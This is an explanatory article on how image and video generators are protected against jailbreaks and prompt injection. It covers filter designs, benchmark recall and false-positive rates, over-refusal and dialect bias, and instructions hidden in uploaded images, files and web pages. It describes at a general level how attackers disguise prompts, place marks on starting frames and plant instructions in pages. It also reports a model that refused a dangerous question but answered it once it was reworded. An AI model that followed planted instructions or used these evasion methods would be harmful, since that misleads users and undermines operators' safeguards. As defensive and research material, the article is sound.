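# Defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection in image and video generators, and their use in commercial services

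## How image and video generators work, and what jailbreaks and prompt injection do to them

Image and video generators are AI models that produce a picture or a short clip from a written description (the prompt), often together with an uploaded image. Companies offer them as public services. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that people make more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's models, by the company's own count. The models that produce birthday cards and product mock-ups can also produce fake sexual images of real people, or a photograph of a political event that never happened. To guard against such uses, companies check the request, alter the model, check the finished picture and suspend accounts.

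Two kinds of attack can undermine these safeguards. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get something the service forbids. In a prompt injection, someone places instructions in material the system reads, such as an uploaded image or a web page, and the system follows them as if they came from the user or operator.

### From prompt to picture

Most generators are diffusion models or closely related flow models. Both start with random noise and turn it into an image through a series of small corrections called denoising steps.

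A text encoder turns the user's prompt into lists of numbers that the image model can use. Stable Diffusion, an early and widely copied model, used an encoder called CLIP that accepts only 77 tokens (words or pieces of words). Newer generators accept longer prompts. According to *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025), Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux add a larger encoder, T5-XXL, while Sana uses Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters. These encoders handle long and intricate prompts better, but they also make prompts harder to screen, because a filter that interprets language less well than the generator may miss what a request means and let it through.

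The generator works on a latent, a compressed numerical form of the image. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced this design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* to save computing. Diffusion models had typically worked on pixels, and one image could take from 25 to 1,000 passes through a large network. Rombach and colleagues first trained a separate encoder and decoder for images. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64, and the repeated passes run on that grid. A single pass through the decoder then produces the full picture. The prompt enters through cross-attention. At several layers, the network compares each part of the grid with the encoded words and gives the most weight to the words that fit that part. Transformers, the network type behind language models, have since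 largely replaced the original image network, but the repeated passes still run on a latent, which a decoder then turns into the picture.

For a flow model the arithmetic is short enough to write out. Let $x$ be a clean latent and $n$ pure noise. Taniguchi, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE-Shield*, a filter that works while the picture is still forming, give the state at time $t$ as

$z_t = t x + (1 - t) n$

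so that $t = 0$ is all noise and $t = 1$ is the finished latent. In training, the model learns to predict the velocity $v = x - n$, the direction that leads from the noise to the image. To generate, the service starts from fresh noise, computes the velocity, moves the latent a little way along it, and repeats. Z-Image-Turbo takes 9 such steps by default and Qwen-Image takes 50. Every step needs a full pass through the model, which is where most of the user's waiting time goes.

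The same equations also give an estimate of the finished latent at any step, $z_t + (1 - t) v$, because the noise terms cancel if the predicted velocity is right. The estimate is rough early on, but a safeguard can inspect it before the service has generated the whole picture.

Video generators apply the same process to a sequence of frames. In *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025), a family of image and video models, the network receives noisy frames and denoises them together. If the user supplies a starting picture, the model uses it as the first frame without adding noise, and a marker distinguishes it from the frames the model must generate. The model therefore receives everything in the picture directly, including any writing.

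OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes an image generator that is built into the chat model and, unlike the company's earlier diffusion model, DALL·E, is autoregressive. It produces an image piece by piece, predicting each piece from those before it, much as a language model produces text. Autoregressive image generators predate latent diffusion, and Rombach and colleagues criticised the versions of their day for needing very heavy compression. Because the new generator is part of a chat model, the model can decline a request in conversation before image generation starts. But the generator can also use the chat model's knowledge and transform uploaded photographs, so there are more ways to misuse it and more material to check. Safeguards that act on denoising steps do not carry over directly, since a purely autoregressive generator has no such steps.

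### What the services forbid

Services forbid much of the same content, including sexual images of real people, child sexual abuse material, gore, extremist propaganda and deceptive political images. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) also covers hate, self-harm, abuse, help with wrongdoing, and fabricated or compromising depictions of real people. Services also restrict characters protected by copyright. Taniguchi and colleagues point out that new characters keep appearing, as do private individuals who need protection, and that a filter built last year was not trained on them.

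Few of these rules simply ban a subject. OpenAI's 2025 policy generally allowed violence in artistic or fictional settings but aimed to stop photorealistic gore in certain contexts, and it let users generate hateful symbols for critical or educational purposes. Rules also change over time. OpenAI tried to stop DALL·E from producing any image of a public figure, but its 2025 generator allowed adult public figures, subject to the other rules and to an opt-out. Whether an image is forbidden depends on the service, the context and the date, so a check that only recognises subjects will get many cases wrong.

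### Two attacks, one harmless example of each

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and gets the service to break one of its operator's rules. For example, if the operator of a colouring-book service has banned dragons, a user might word a request for a dragon so that the service fails to recognise it and produces the picture.

Another user of the same service might upload a photograph of a castle and ask for an outline to colour in. If someone else has added small print to the photograph telling the system to put a balloon over the tower, and the outline comes back with a balloon, that is a prompt injection. The balloon breaks no rule and the user has done nothing wrong, but the outline is not what they asked for.

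Sources differ on what "prompt injection" covers. Willison (2024), a programmer who coined the term, complained that people kept using it for jailbreaking. He defines it as an attack on an application that joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt written by its developer, so text typed by the user can count. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls that case "direct" prompt injection and reserves "indirect" for instructions that a third party plants in outside resources. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses the term only for the third-party case. This narrow sense is more useful for image services because it separates attacks by the user from attacks in which the user is the likely victim. A single attack can still be both a prompt injection and a jailbreak, as when planted text leads the system to draw something forbidden.

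In *In-Video Instructions* (2025), researchers drew short texts and arrows on the first frame of a video and gave it to existing generators without retraining them. The models followed the marks as directions for moving objects or the camera, even without a written prompt. The researchers added the marks to control the clip, not to attack the models, but the generators had no way to identify who had added them. NIST gives the same explanation for the weakness in language models, where data and instructions arrive through one channel. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a mode that uses live web search results to make an image, which adds pages written by strangers to the system's input.

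### The protected system in symbols

Jin, Weng and colleagues, in *JailbreakDiffBench*, a benchmark for attacks and defences, reduce a protected service to three parts. A prompt check $C_p$ takes a prompt $p$ and returns 1 for "allowed" or 0 for "blocked". A generator $D$ turns the prompt into an image $D(p)$. An output check $C_i$ looks at the image and again returns 1 or 0. The user receives $D(p)$ only if

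$C_p(p) = 1$ and $C_i(D(p)) = 1$.

If the prompt check returns 0, the generator never runs. The output check runs after generation, so if it returns 0, the service has already done all the computation needed to generate the output but doesn't show it to the user.

A jailbreak starts from a forbidden prompt $p$ and replaces it with another prompt, $p'$. Jin and colleagues count it as successful only if all of the following hold:

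- $C_p(p') = 1$: the new prompt passes the prompt check.
- $C_i(D(p')) = 1$: the resulting image passes the output check.
- An independent judge finds that the image does contain forbidden content.
- The image matches the original prompt $p$, the one the attacker cared about.

The judge has to be separate from the output check, or every image that passed the check would count as safe by definition. The last condition, that the image matches what the attacker wanted, is easy to overlook but important. An attacker who wanted a dragon and got a lizard has passed both checks but gained nothing. Disguising a request tends to pull the picture away from what the attacker wanted, so tests that omit this condition can overstate how well an attack works. Jin and colleagues score the match from 0 to 1, and their formal definition requires a 1. Anyone running a real test has to choose a lower cut-off,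 and the reported success rate will depend on that choice.

The formula also shows how a second check can reduce the number of missed attacks. If the prompt check misses 20% of attacks and the output check misses 10%, the two together would miss 2%, provided that their mistakes were unrelated. But their mistakes may well be related, and the pair would then miss more than 2%. NIST warns that detection systems can fail in the same places as the models they monitor.

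Prompt injection does not quite fit the notation, which allows only a text prompt. We can fix this by writing the image as $D(p, m)$, where $m$ stands for the uploaded pictures and web pages that come with the request. A check that reads only $p$ will not flag the castle and its balloon, because the instruction is in $m$.

### Who holds the model

All this assumes that the attacker has to go through the service, sending requests and seeing what comes back. NIST calls that query access. A person who can edit the web pages or pictures that a system will read has resource control, which prompt injection requires. Someone who can change the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) has model control, and a developer who publishes the weights gives everyone that control.

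Publishing the weights removes the outer safeguards, because $C_p$ and $C_i$ are separate programs that the company runs on its own machines. Anyone with the weights can run $D$ at home and receive $D(p)$ for every $p$, forbidden or not, without a jailbreak. Even if the developer ships a filter with the weights, users can leave it out. Banning someone's account also no longer stops them from using the model.

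The only protections that remain are those the developer built into the weights, for example by keeping certain pictures out of the training data or by concept erasure, which edits a trained model so that it no longer draws a chosen subject. These protections are weaker than they look, because anyone who holds the weights can train the model further. NIST lists such retraining as a separate class of attack, and notes that some hosted services make it partly possible by letting customers fine-tune a model.

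Attacks developed on open models can also threaten hosted services. NIST notes that attacks found with full access to an open language model can transfer to closed ones. An attacker who can only send queries is still in a much weaker position, because every attempt passes through the checks and the company can log it. Measuring how far patience and repeated attempts make up for this requires tests with adaptive attackers, who design the attack around the defence.

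### Counting the mistakes

A check's recall is the share of violating items it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of permitted items it wrongly flags. Many checks produce a score, and the service blocks anything that scores above a threshold the operator picks. Lowering the threshold makes the check stricter, which raises both rates. For example, OpenAI has a classifier that estimates whether an uploaded photograph shows a child, and the company has said that it tuned the classifier to label doubtful cases as children. The classifier correctly identified 97% of the photorealistic children in the test set, but only 77.6% of the photorealistic adults.

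Even a small false-positive rate matters because most requests are innocent. In a hypothetical million requests, of which 1,000 break the rules, a check with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would stop 950 bad requests and 9,990 good ones, so more than nine in ten of its refusals would be mistakes. At 3 billion permitted images a week, even a 0.1% rate would mean 3 million wrong refusals a week.

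Over-refusal is a false positive by the system as a whole, when it refuses a user's request that the policy allows. Its rate can exceed the false-positive rate of any single check, because each check adds its own errors and a chat model may decline before any check runs. The rate also depends heavily on the test prompts. In OpenAI's tests of its 2025 generator with all safeguards on, the system complied with 85.6% of the acceptable requests from hired testers who were trying to break it, and with 99.3% of those written to resemble ordinary use.

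Each of these measures also depends on correctly labelled items. Jin and colleagues had people relabel I2P, a widely used collection of supposedly harmful image prompts, and found that 36.3% of the prompts were safe or unrelated to image safety. A filter that correctly allowed those prompts would have had lower recall under the old labels.

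## Checking the request before anything is drawn

Stopping a forbidden request takes the least computation at the prompt stage. The four main kinds of prompt check, roughly from least to most computation, are word lists, small trained classifiers, tests on the numbers that the generator's text encoder produces, and large language models that apply a written policy.

### A common test, and an audit of its prompts

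In the broadest comparison, JailbreakDiffBench, Jin and colleagues ran each of ten checkers on 10,000 benign prompts filtered from a collection of real users' requests, 3,750 unsafe prompts from seven sources, and 2,000 jailbreak prompts from an earlier attack study. Five people labelled each item independently. A label needed three votes, and the annotators discussed any item for which no label received three.

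The annotators found that 36.8% of the 8,797 prompts gathered from existing collections as harmful were harmless or unrelated to image safety. The same was true of 371 of the 500 prompts sampled from the forum 4chan. In I2P, the share was 36.3%, and the annotators moved another 35.1% to copyright, a category missing from the original labels. Relabelling reduced the share of sexual prompts in I2P from 17.7% to 2.6%.

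| Checker | Kind | Recall | False-positive rate | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-Word-Matcher | word list | 15.6% | 1.6% | 1 ms |
| NSFW-Text-Classifier | small classifier | 83.5% | 14.6% | 18 ms |
| DistilBERT checker | small classifier | 63.5% | 2.2% | 17 ms |
| DistilRoBERTa checker | small classifier | 40.7% | 1.1% | 31 ms |
| Azure | moderation service | 32.4% | 0.2% | not given |
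| Google | moderation service | 75.9% | 9.6% | not given |
| OpenAI | moderation service | 43.8% | 0.1% | not given |
| Llama Guard 3 | language model | 0% | 0% | 1,373 ms |
| GPT-4o-mini | language model | 84.0% | 13.8% | not given |
| GPT-4o-mini with examples | language model | 76.6% | 6.7% | not given |
| GPT-4o | language model | 90.8% | 54.8% | not given |
| GPT-4o with examples | language model | 86.7% | 28.7% | not given |

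The recall column combines ordinary unsafe prompts with jailbreak prompts, which makes some of the checkers look better than they are. When the category results are weighted by size, the DistilBERT checker caught about 46% of the ordinary unsafe prompts but 97% of the jailbreak prompts. The test used existing jailbreak prompts without adapting them to the checker, so high recall on them is little evidence of how well a checker would stop an attacker who does adapt.

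### Word lists

A word list check blocks a prompt whenever its raw text contains a forbidden word (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*). The operator can add a name to the list in minutes, without training anything, and can see exactly which word caused a block.

People can describe a thing without naming it, so a list containing "dragon" would let through every description of a dragon that avoids the word. The list that Jin and colleagues tested caught 47% of prompts about abuse but only 8% of those about illegal activities. Harmless prompts can also contain listed words. Listing "dragon" might block a picture of dragon fruit, and one of the benign prompts collected for *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes bridesmaid dresses in nude tones.

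*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), another benchmark of unsafe image requests, includes a better keyword list, written category by category. On the benchmark's own prompts, this list beat a trained text classifier and two image classifiers. But the same researchers assembled the prompts and wrote the list, after finding that existing lists missed many of the risks in their collection. The result shows that a list can be made to fit a known set of requests, but not how well it would work on new ones.

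### Small text classifiers

A small classifier also checks the text, but it uses the whole sentence. It splits the prompt into tokens and passes them through a compact language model, often DistilBERT, that developers have fine-tuned on prompts labelled safe or unsafe. The model outputs the probability that the prompt is unsafe, and the service blocks the prompt if that probability exceeds a threshold, commonly 0.5.

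Of the three classifiers in the table, the most sensitive wrongly blocked about one permitted request in seven. The most lenient wrongly blocked about one in a hundred, but it caught only 3% of the prompts about illegal activities. All three were weak on copyright, with recall of 45%, 28% and 5%. Recognising protected characters requires knowledge of those particular characters, who may be missing from a small model's training data.

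Commercial moderation services do the same job on the provider's computers. OpenAI's returns a score for each category of harm. At the default cut-off, it caught 43.8% of violating prompts. Its scores ranked violating prompts above benign ones more reliably than any other system's in the comparison, with a randomly chosen violating prompt scoring higher than a randomly chosen benign one 93% of the time. An operator could therefore catch more violating prompts by lowering the cut-off.

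Some of the apparent misses also reflect differences between policies. The written policy that Jin and colleagues used counts references to political figures and famous people as violations, whereas OpenAI's 2025 image policy allowed adult public figures. OpenAI's moderation service flagged only 16% of the prompts in that category and 5% of those in the copyright category. A service built around other harms would do badly in these categories even if it worked as intended.

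In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested these two types of check on 2,216 harmful prompts and 2,400 harmless ones in standard American English. NSFW-T, an open classifier built on DistilBERT, caught 71.6% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's service caught 30.0% and wrongly flagged 0.2%. This trade-off had changed little since the earlier benchmark.

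Kim and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 translate every prompt into five English dialects. NSFW-T's false-positive rate rose to 43.8% for Chicano English and 32.4% for African American English, barely changed for Indian English, and fell to 8.0% for Jamaican English. OpenAI's service instead missed more harmful prompts; its recall fell by 4.6 percentage points for Jamaican English and 3.1 for African American English. In German, its recall fell from 31.9% for the standard language to 24.1% for Bavarian.

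Unfamiliar spelling alone doesn't explain this. When the researchers added random typing errors that moved the text's embedding about as far as the dialect had, NSFW-T's false-positive rate changed by less than half a percentage point. The translations were machine-generated and no native speakers checked them, so the exact figures may not hold for real users. Still, a classifier that wrongly blocks 44% of one group's harmless requests is unusable for that group, even if it performs well on average.

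The remedy seems to require little dialect data. When Kim and colleagues trained DistilBERT on standard English alone, its accuracy for the worst-served group was 68%. Training on equal amounts of each variety raised this to 99.95%. Even when dialects made up only 1% of the training data, the average gap in false positives stayed below 0.2 points.

### Checks on the generator's own embedding

Instead of the words, a check can work on the embedding, the lists of numbers that the generator's text encoder makes from the prompt.

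One method compares the prompt with a set of known bad phrases. Let $f(p)$ be the embedding of the prompt, and let $U$ be the set of reference phrases. The check blocks the prompt if

$\max_{r \in U} \cos(f(p), f(r)) > \tau$

where the cosine measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction and $\tau$ is the threshold. A paraphrase can score close to the phrase it replaces even if they share no words. Zhao and colleagues use this formula with a separate sentence encoder, and extend it to rules about context: their check also flags a prompt that lies close both to a sensitive place, such as a parliament, and to an act that would be out of place there. The limits are the choice of reference phrases and the threshold. Latent Guard, a check of this type that adds a trained layer to the text embedding, had 37.3% recall and a 3.8% false-positive rate in the tests by Kim and colleagues.

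GuardT2I uses a language model to translate a prompt's embedding back into ordinary words, which makes the hidden meaning of an odd-looking prompt easier to inspect. The translation can also go wrong with harmless prompts. Qi and colleagues found that GuardT2I refused 48% of one set of harmless photo captions and 73% of another.

A classifier can also be trained directly on the embedding. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of safeguards from Alibaba, averages the embeddings of all the tokens in the prompt and feeds the result to a small network that grades sexual content and gore by severity and identifies five protected characters. Because the encoder has to run anyway, the check adds only 6 to 16 million parameters, while the two separate text classifiers it was compared with have 182 and 282 million.

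Across five current generators, the embedding check wrongly flagged 3.8% to 6.6% of benign prompts, compared with 8.0% and 13.1% for the separate classifiers. The embedding check was also modestly more accurate in every risk category. For sexual content, for example, its accuracy was 93.0% to 93.8%, compared with 90.7% for the better separate classifier.

That is good evidence that a check can work with little computation, but it doesn't show that using the generator's own encoder helps. Several of these encoders are language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, while the separate classifiers use much smaller models. A separate check built on an equally large model might do as well, though it would need more computation. Wang and colleagues also trained and tested their check on prompts produced by the same process, and they leave resistance to adversarial rewriting for future work.

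### SafeGuider, step by step

SafeGuider combines an embedding check with an alternative to refusal. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, CLIP turns a prompt into 77 rows of 768 numbers, one row for each token, including a marker for the end of the text. Qi and colleagues found that this marker gathers more information from the rest of the prompt than any other token does. They also found that the marker's rows formed distinct clusters for harmless captions and for two classes of attack, one that substitutes words and one that adds strings of symbols.

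The method works as follows:

1. The text encoder processes the prompt, as it would anyway, and SafeGuider takes the end-of-text row.
2. A three-layer network turns the row into a safety score between 0 and 1. If the score is above 0.5, the generator draws the request unchanged.
3. If the score is lower, the software removes each token in turn and recomputes the score, which shows which tokens contribute most to the problem.
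4. It then searches through combinations of removals, keeping the six best candidates at each stage, to a depth of 25. It looks for a version that scores at least 0.8 for safety and whose end-of-text row still has a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the original.
5. The generator draws from the embedding of the tokens that remain.

The method only removes words from a request, unlike the language models that write a new one. In the colouring-book service, a request for a dragon beside a castle might therefore produce only a castle.

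Qi and colleagues built the recogniser from 9,275 harmless captions and 10,585 attack prompts, using about four fifths of them for training. If $s_i$ is the safety score of prompt $i$, training minimises

$L = -\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{\text{safe}} \log s_i - \frac{1}{N_u}\sum_{\text{unsafe}} \log(1 - s_i)$

where $N_s$ and $N_u$ are the numbers of safe and unsafe prompts. The formula averages each group separately, so the larger group doesn't dominate.

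With Stable Diffusion 1.4, the highest attack success rate that Qi and colleagues report for SafeGuider, meaning the share of unsafe prompts its recogniser let through, is 5.48%, on the sexual prompts in I2P. On the same collection, OpenAI's moderation service let through 91% and a small text classifier 25%. SafeGuider's rate was higher with FLUX.1, a newer generator, at 6.44%.

The figure also excludes the pictures that SafeGuider makes instead of refusing. On the I2P sexual prompts, the full method removed 83.3% of the nudity that an automatic detector found in the unprotected output, and across all the collections of sexual prompts it removed between 81.7% and 93.3%. An operator who wants the strongest protection would therefore use the recogniser alone and refuse the prompts it flags.

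Qi and colleagues report very low false-positive rates, 0.70% and 0.15%, but they measured them on photo captions, and the safe half of the training data was also captions. The attack prompts came from collections written for image generators, so the recogniser may have partly learned to tell captions from generator prompts. A test on ordinary users' requests, like the 10,000 in JailbreakDiffBench, would show how much this matters.

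SafeGuider's recogniser adds almost no time. Generating an image took 64.98 seconds without SafeGuider and 65.02 seconds with the recogniser alone. The full method took 76.85 seconds on average, or 11.87 more, but only some of the prompts needed the search. Running the search on every prompt added 22.6 seconds, which is probably closer to the extra wait for a user whose request is flagged. That delay is tolerable when generation already takes a minute, but less so with a fast generator. Wang and colleagues needed about 5 seconds per image with Z-Image-Turbo, though on different hardware.

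### Language models with a written policy

A large language model can apply rules it was not trained on. The operator supplies a policy and the user's prompt, and the model returns a decision. The operator can change a rule by editing the policy. The policy that Jin and colleagues gave to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini describes nine kinds of forbidden content in a sentence or two each and asks for a one-word answer.

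This approach did best on copyright and political prompts, where the smaller checks did worst. GPT-4o caught 88% of the copyright prompts and 94% of the political ones, but it also flagged 55% of the benign prompts. The policy may be part of the reason, since it lists famous people, brand logos and copyrighted artwork so broadly that a model applying it literally will block many prompts. Adding worked examples to the instructions cut GPT-4o's false-positive rate to 29% and GPT-4o-mini's from 14% to 7%, with some loss of recall. With the examples, GPT-4o-mini had the highest overall accuracy of the checkers compared, at 87%.

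Meta trained Llama Guard 3 to classify the prompts and responses of chat models under 14 fixed hazard categories, according to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), a paper on newer guard models. In JailbreakDiffBench it flagged no prompts, harmful or benign. Missing all 5,750 violating prompts, many of them sexual or hateful, looks more like a mismatch between the model and the test than a fair measure of its ability. The result still shows that a guard built for chat needs testing on image prompts before anyone relies on it.

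Its 1,373 milliseconds per prompt exceed the 100-millisecond limit that *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a filter for chat prompts, sets for real-time systems. Image services can tolerate a longer delay, because users already wait seconds for the picture. *Predict, Don't React* (2026), a study of guards for chat models, argues that a guard's delay matters mainly in relation to the speed of the generator, and adds that optimised serving software can reduce the delay. The guard in that study works while the chat model is still writing. An image service could likewise start drawing while the check runs, though this would waste some computing when the check rejects a prompt.

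The language models are now the most dated part of this comparison. OpenAI has released several generations of models since GPT-4o, and Meta has followed Llama Guard 3 with Llama Guard 4. *GuardReasoner-Omni* also describes Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, the multilingual PolyGuard, and an early safety reasoning model, a type of guard that reads a policy and reasons through whether the content breaks it before deciding. Current models may well make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o did, but we can't tell how many fewer from the 2025 figures. The small classifiers and OpenAI's moderation service, by contrast, were still standard test subjects in 2026.

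### When the check and the generator read a prompt differently

A text check predicts a picture from the words of a prompt, but the generator produces it from its own encoding of those words, shaped by its training. Where the two differ, the check can pass a prompt that leads to a forbidden image. Some prompts look meaningless to a text classifier but have an embedding close to a forbidden subject. Others are clear, but the generator has learned associations that the words don't state. Zhao and colleagues give the example of "zombie", an innocuous word that tends to produce violent imagery.

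Generators also handle negation badly. A request for a sign forbidding dragons may well produce a dragon. A language model checking the prompt could understand it correctly, fail to predict the dragon, and let the prompt through. To catch such cases, Zhao and colleagues parse the prompt's grammar and flag any word such as "not" or "forbidden" that applies to something unsafe.

I2P suggests that the gap between what a prompt asks for and what the generator draws can be wide. Jin and colleagues relabelled its prompts and found that very few ask for sexual content. Yet Qi and colleagues measured a 60% rate of unsafe output when they ran its sexual subset through an unprotected Stable Diffusion 2.1. The two groups may have used different selections of prompts, and nudity detectors make mistakes, but the difference is too large to ignore.

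One defence is to check the prompt's embedding, since that is what the generator uses. This removes one kind of disguise, because the check must treat prompts with the same embedding alike. An attacker therefore gains nothing by changing the text in ways that leave the embedding unchanged.

Qi and colleagues tested SafeGuider against an attacker with full knowledge of how it works. In the attacker's best result, 1.84% of the attacked prompts both passed the recogniser and produced forbidden content, up from 0.46% without adaptation. When the attacker aimed only to pass the recogniser, 7.34% of prompts got through, but only 13% of those produced forbidden content. Jin and colleagues saw a similar trade-off between evading a text check and producing harmful content. With GPT-4o-mini checking prompts and a classifier checking images, two classes of attack passed both checks in about half or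 more of all attempts, but human reviewers confirmed harmful content in at most 8%.

These results are encouraging, but they come from the defence's own designers and cover one set of attack prompts. *PromptSafe* (2025), which uses a classifier on the pooled embedding to decide how strongly to intervene, reports less favourable results. When the attacker altered the embedding directly, the classifier's scores became unreliable, and the usual pattern for harmful and harmless prompts was reversed. An attacker who can only type prompts can't alter the embedding this way, so the test shows a weakness in the classifier more than a practical break-in. A separate attack on the training of the *PromptSafe* defence raised the share of unsafe images from 6.25% to 9.13%.

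The check is weak partly because it uses only a summary of the embedding. SafeGuider uses one row and InGuard an average of the rows, while the generator uses all of them. FLUX.1 has two text encoders, and Qi and colleagues had to retrain their recogniser for the second. They suggest running CLIP separately for generators whose own encoder is inaccessible, but then the check again interprets the prompt differently from the generator.

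An embedding check also inherits the encoder's quirks. In Kim and colleagues' dialect tests, Latent Guard's false-positive rate rose from 3.8% to 8.1% for African American English and 8.6% for Singaporean English.

The same prompt can produce different pictures depending on the model and, within one model, on the random starting noise, so even a perfect reading of the prompt's embedding could miss an unsafe result. Wang and colleagues gave the same sexual prompts to five generators without safeguards, and an automatic judge flagged 77% of the images from HunyuanImage-2.1 but only 31% of those from FLUX.2-klein. *DiSCO* (2026), which adjusts prompts by comparing them with a system's own safe and unsafe outputs, attributes the unsafe images that get past other defences to the range of pictures the generator has learned to make. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion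 Models* (2025) notes that image classifiers can pick up subtle visual cues that are hard to detect from the prompt.

Checking the embedding therefore narrows the gap but doesn't close it. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) checks one stage later, measuring how the image network responds to the prompt during the first few denoising steps, so drawing has to begin before the prompt can be judged.

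## Rewriting requests, and resisting instructions hidden in images and web pages

In many current services, a language model reads the user's message and writes the prompt that the generator receives. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode in which the model can also search the web, reason about what it finds and produce several images from one short request.

As a safeguard, this language model can suggest an alternative as well as accept or refuse a request. If someone asks the colouring-book service for a dragon, the model might decline, or it might explain the rule and offer a giant lizard. But it also reads uploaded pictures, files and web pages, so anyone who can put text in those may be able to influence what it writes.

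### Changing a request instead of refusing it

The simplest kind of rewriting needs no training. Zhao and colleagues pass each flagged prompt to a language model with instructions suited to the problem, such as removing explicit content. The service uses the new prompt only if it passes a follow-up safety check, which is necessary because a rewritten prompt can still have the original problem. *OVERT* (2025), a benchmark for over-refusal, includes an instruction for a model to make a prompt safer while keeping the sensitive words and as much of the original meaning as possible. If the meaning itself breaks the rules, a rewrite cannot preserve it and also be safe.

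Rewriting can also change harmless requests. In *SPOT* (2026), a language model replaces only the risky words in a prompt. However, its instructions count a "dark mood" as a reason for replacement, and a second model judges whether the result would suit a children's picture book. That standard fits a colouring-book service, but a service for adults that applied it would also brighten harmless scenes, such as a gloomy castle, and its users might not know why. The over-refusal rate wouldn't include these changes, because the service didn't refuse the requests.

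In *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), a vision-language model, which reads both images and text, examines the prompt and the finished image, and changes the prompt only if the image is unsafe. This can catch a word like "zombie", which a text check would pass. When the image is unsafe, the service has to throw it away and generate at least one more.

### Safe completions

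OpenAI trains the language model itself to look for a permitted way of helping, an approach it calls safe completions. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in chat models. Older models learned to judge the user's apparent intention and then either comply or refuse, which made them sensitive to wording. OpenAI's o3, for example, refused a dangerous technical question but answered it in full when it was phrased more neutrally.

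Training has two stages. First, a reasoning model receives each request with the written policy and produces an answer. The developers then remove the policy from each example and train the new model on what remains, so that it learns to apply the rules without being given them. The examples include full answers to harmless requests, general answers that leave out dangerous detail, and refusals that suggest an alternative.

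The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training favours those with high scores. Each answer receives a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

$r = h \cdot s$

As an invented example, suppose full compliance with a forbidden request scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal that offers a good alternative might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. If training rewarded only the decision to refuse, both refusals would earn the same reward.

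Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training and compared them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion version was safer on requests that had both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on openly malicious ones. Its safe answers were also more helpful.

These results concern written answers, which can stay general and leave out the dangerous part. This is harder to do in a picture, so the safe version will often have to show something else. OpenAI has nevertheless trained the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 to transform requests in this way. In OpenAI's own tests, 6.7% of images from the thinking mode broke the rules before any blocking, compared with 22.0% from the ordinary mode.

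The language model is also a new target, because attackers can try to make it write the forbidden prompt. CybersecAsia reported that researchers had weakened ChatGPT's image safeguards in January 2026 by manipulating the model's context. A service can limit this risk by checking what the language model wrote as well as what the user typed. OpenAI first screens the request with classifiers, then uses a safety reasoning model to check all the text and images that go to the image generator.

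### How outside instructions get in

The best-documented route is an uploaded picture. In *VPA-Guard*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested video generators on 452 attack samples that conveyed the forbidden request mainly through images, using either marks on a starting picture or a pair of pictures for the beginning and end of the clip. The attacks succeeded in 74.8% of attempts against Google's Veo 3.1 and in every attempt against Alibaba's Wan 2.7.

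In these tests the researchers acted as the user, so the attacks were jailbreaks delivered through a picture. The results don't show how often marks added by a stranger would divert an ordinary user's request. The harm would also be different, because the user might receive a product photograph with a rival's logo in it, or an offensive picture they didn't ask for.

A reference file could do similar damage. For instance, a style guide for a company's advertisements might contain a hidden instruction to change a price or add a slogan. OpenAI has added templates and shared prompts to ChatGPT Images 2.5, and these could also introduce harmful instructions if users run other people's prompts without reading them closely.

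Generators that search the web before producing an image can encounter hidden instructions in the pages they read. If a user asks for an infographic comparing local schools, a page in the search results could contain an instruction to recommend one of them. A page can also give a false figure, which defences against prompt injection won't catch. Output from other tools, such as a database or a mapping service, carries the same risks when it contains text that outsiders can edit.

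The measurements for files, web pages and tool output come from chat models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the results of OpenAI's August 2026 tests. When an automated attacker addressed GPT-5.6 Sol directly as the user, about 0.05% of attempts succeeded, compared with 3.77% when the instructions were in material the model read through a tool. The rates for these hidden instructions were 3.32% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

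These rates come from OpenAI's test environments and don't measure the chance of a break-in during ordinary use. Even so, 3.77% is uncomfortably high if attackers can keep trying, because twenty independent attempts at that rate would have a 54% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports no test of prompt injection, so it is unclear whether the image service does better or worse than the chat models.

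### Separating instructions from data

The main defence in chat models is to rank instructions by source. Developers train the model to put the operator's rules first and the user's request second, and to give no authority to anything in a file or on a web page. Software can help by labelling outside text as data before passing it to the model.

Neither measure guarantees protection. Training makes the model likely, but not certain, to respect the ranking, and the label reaches the model through the same channel as the text it labels. Still, OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, a later chat model, as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol.

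Pictures are harder to handle this way, because a label can identify the user as the source of a photograph but not who drew an arrow on it. An image editor can't ignore all arrows and handwriting, since many users add them on purpose. ChatGPT Images 2.5, for example, offers image generation from sketches.

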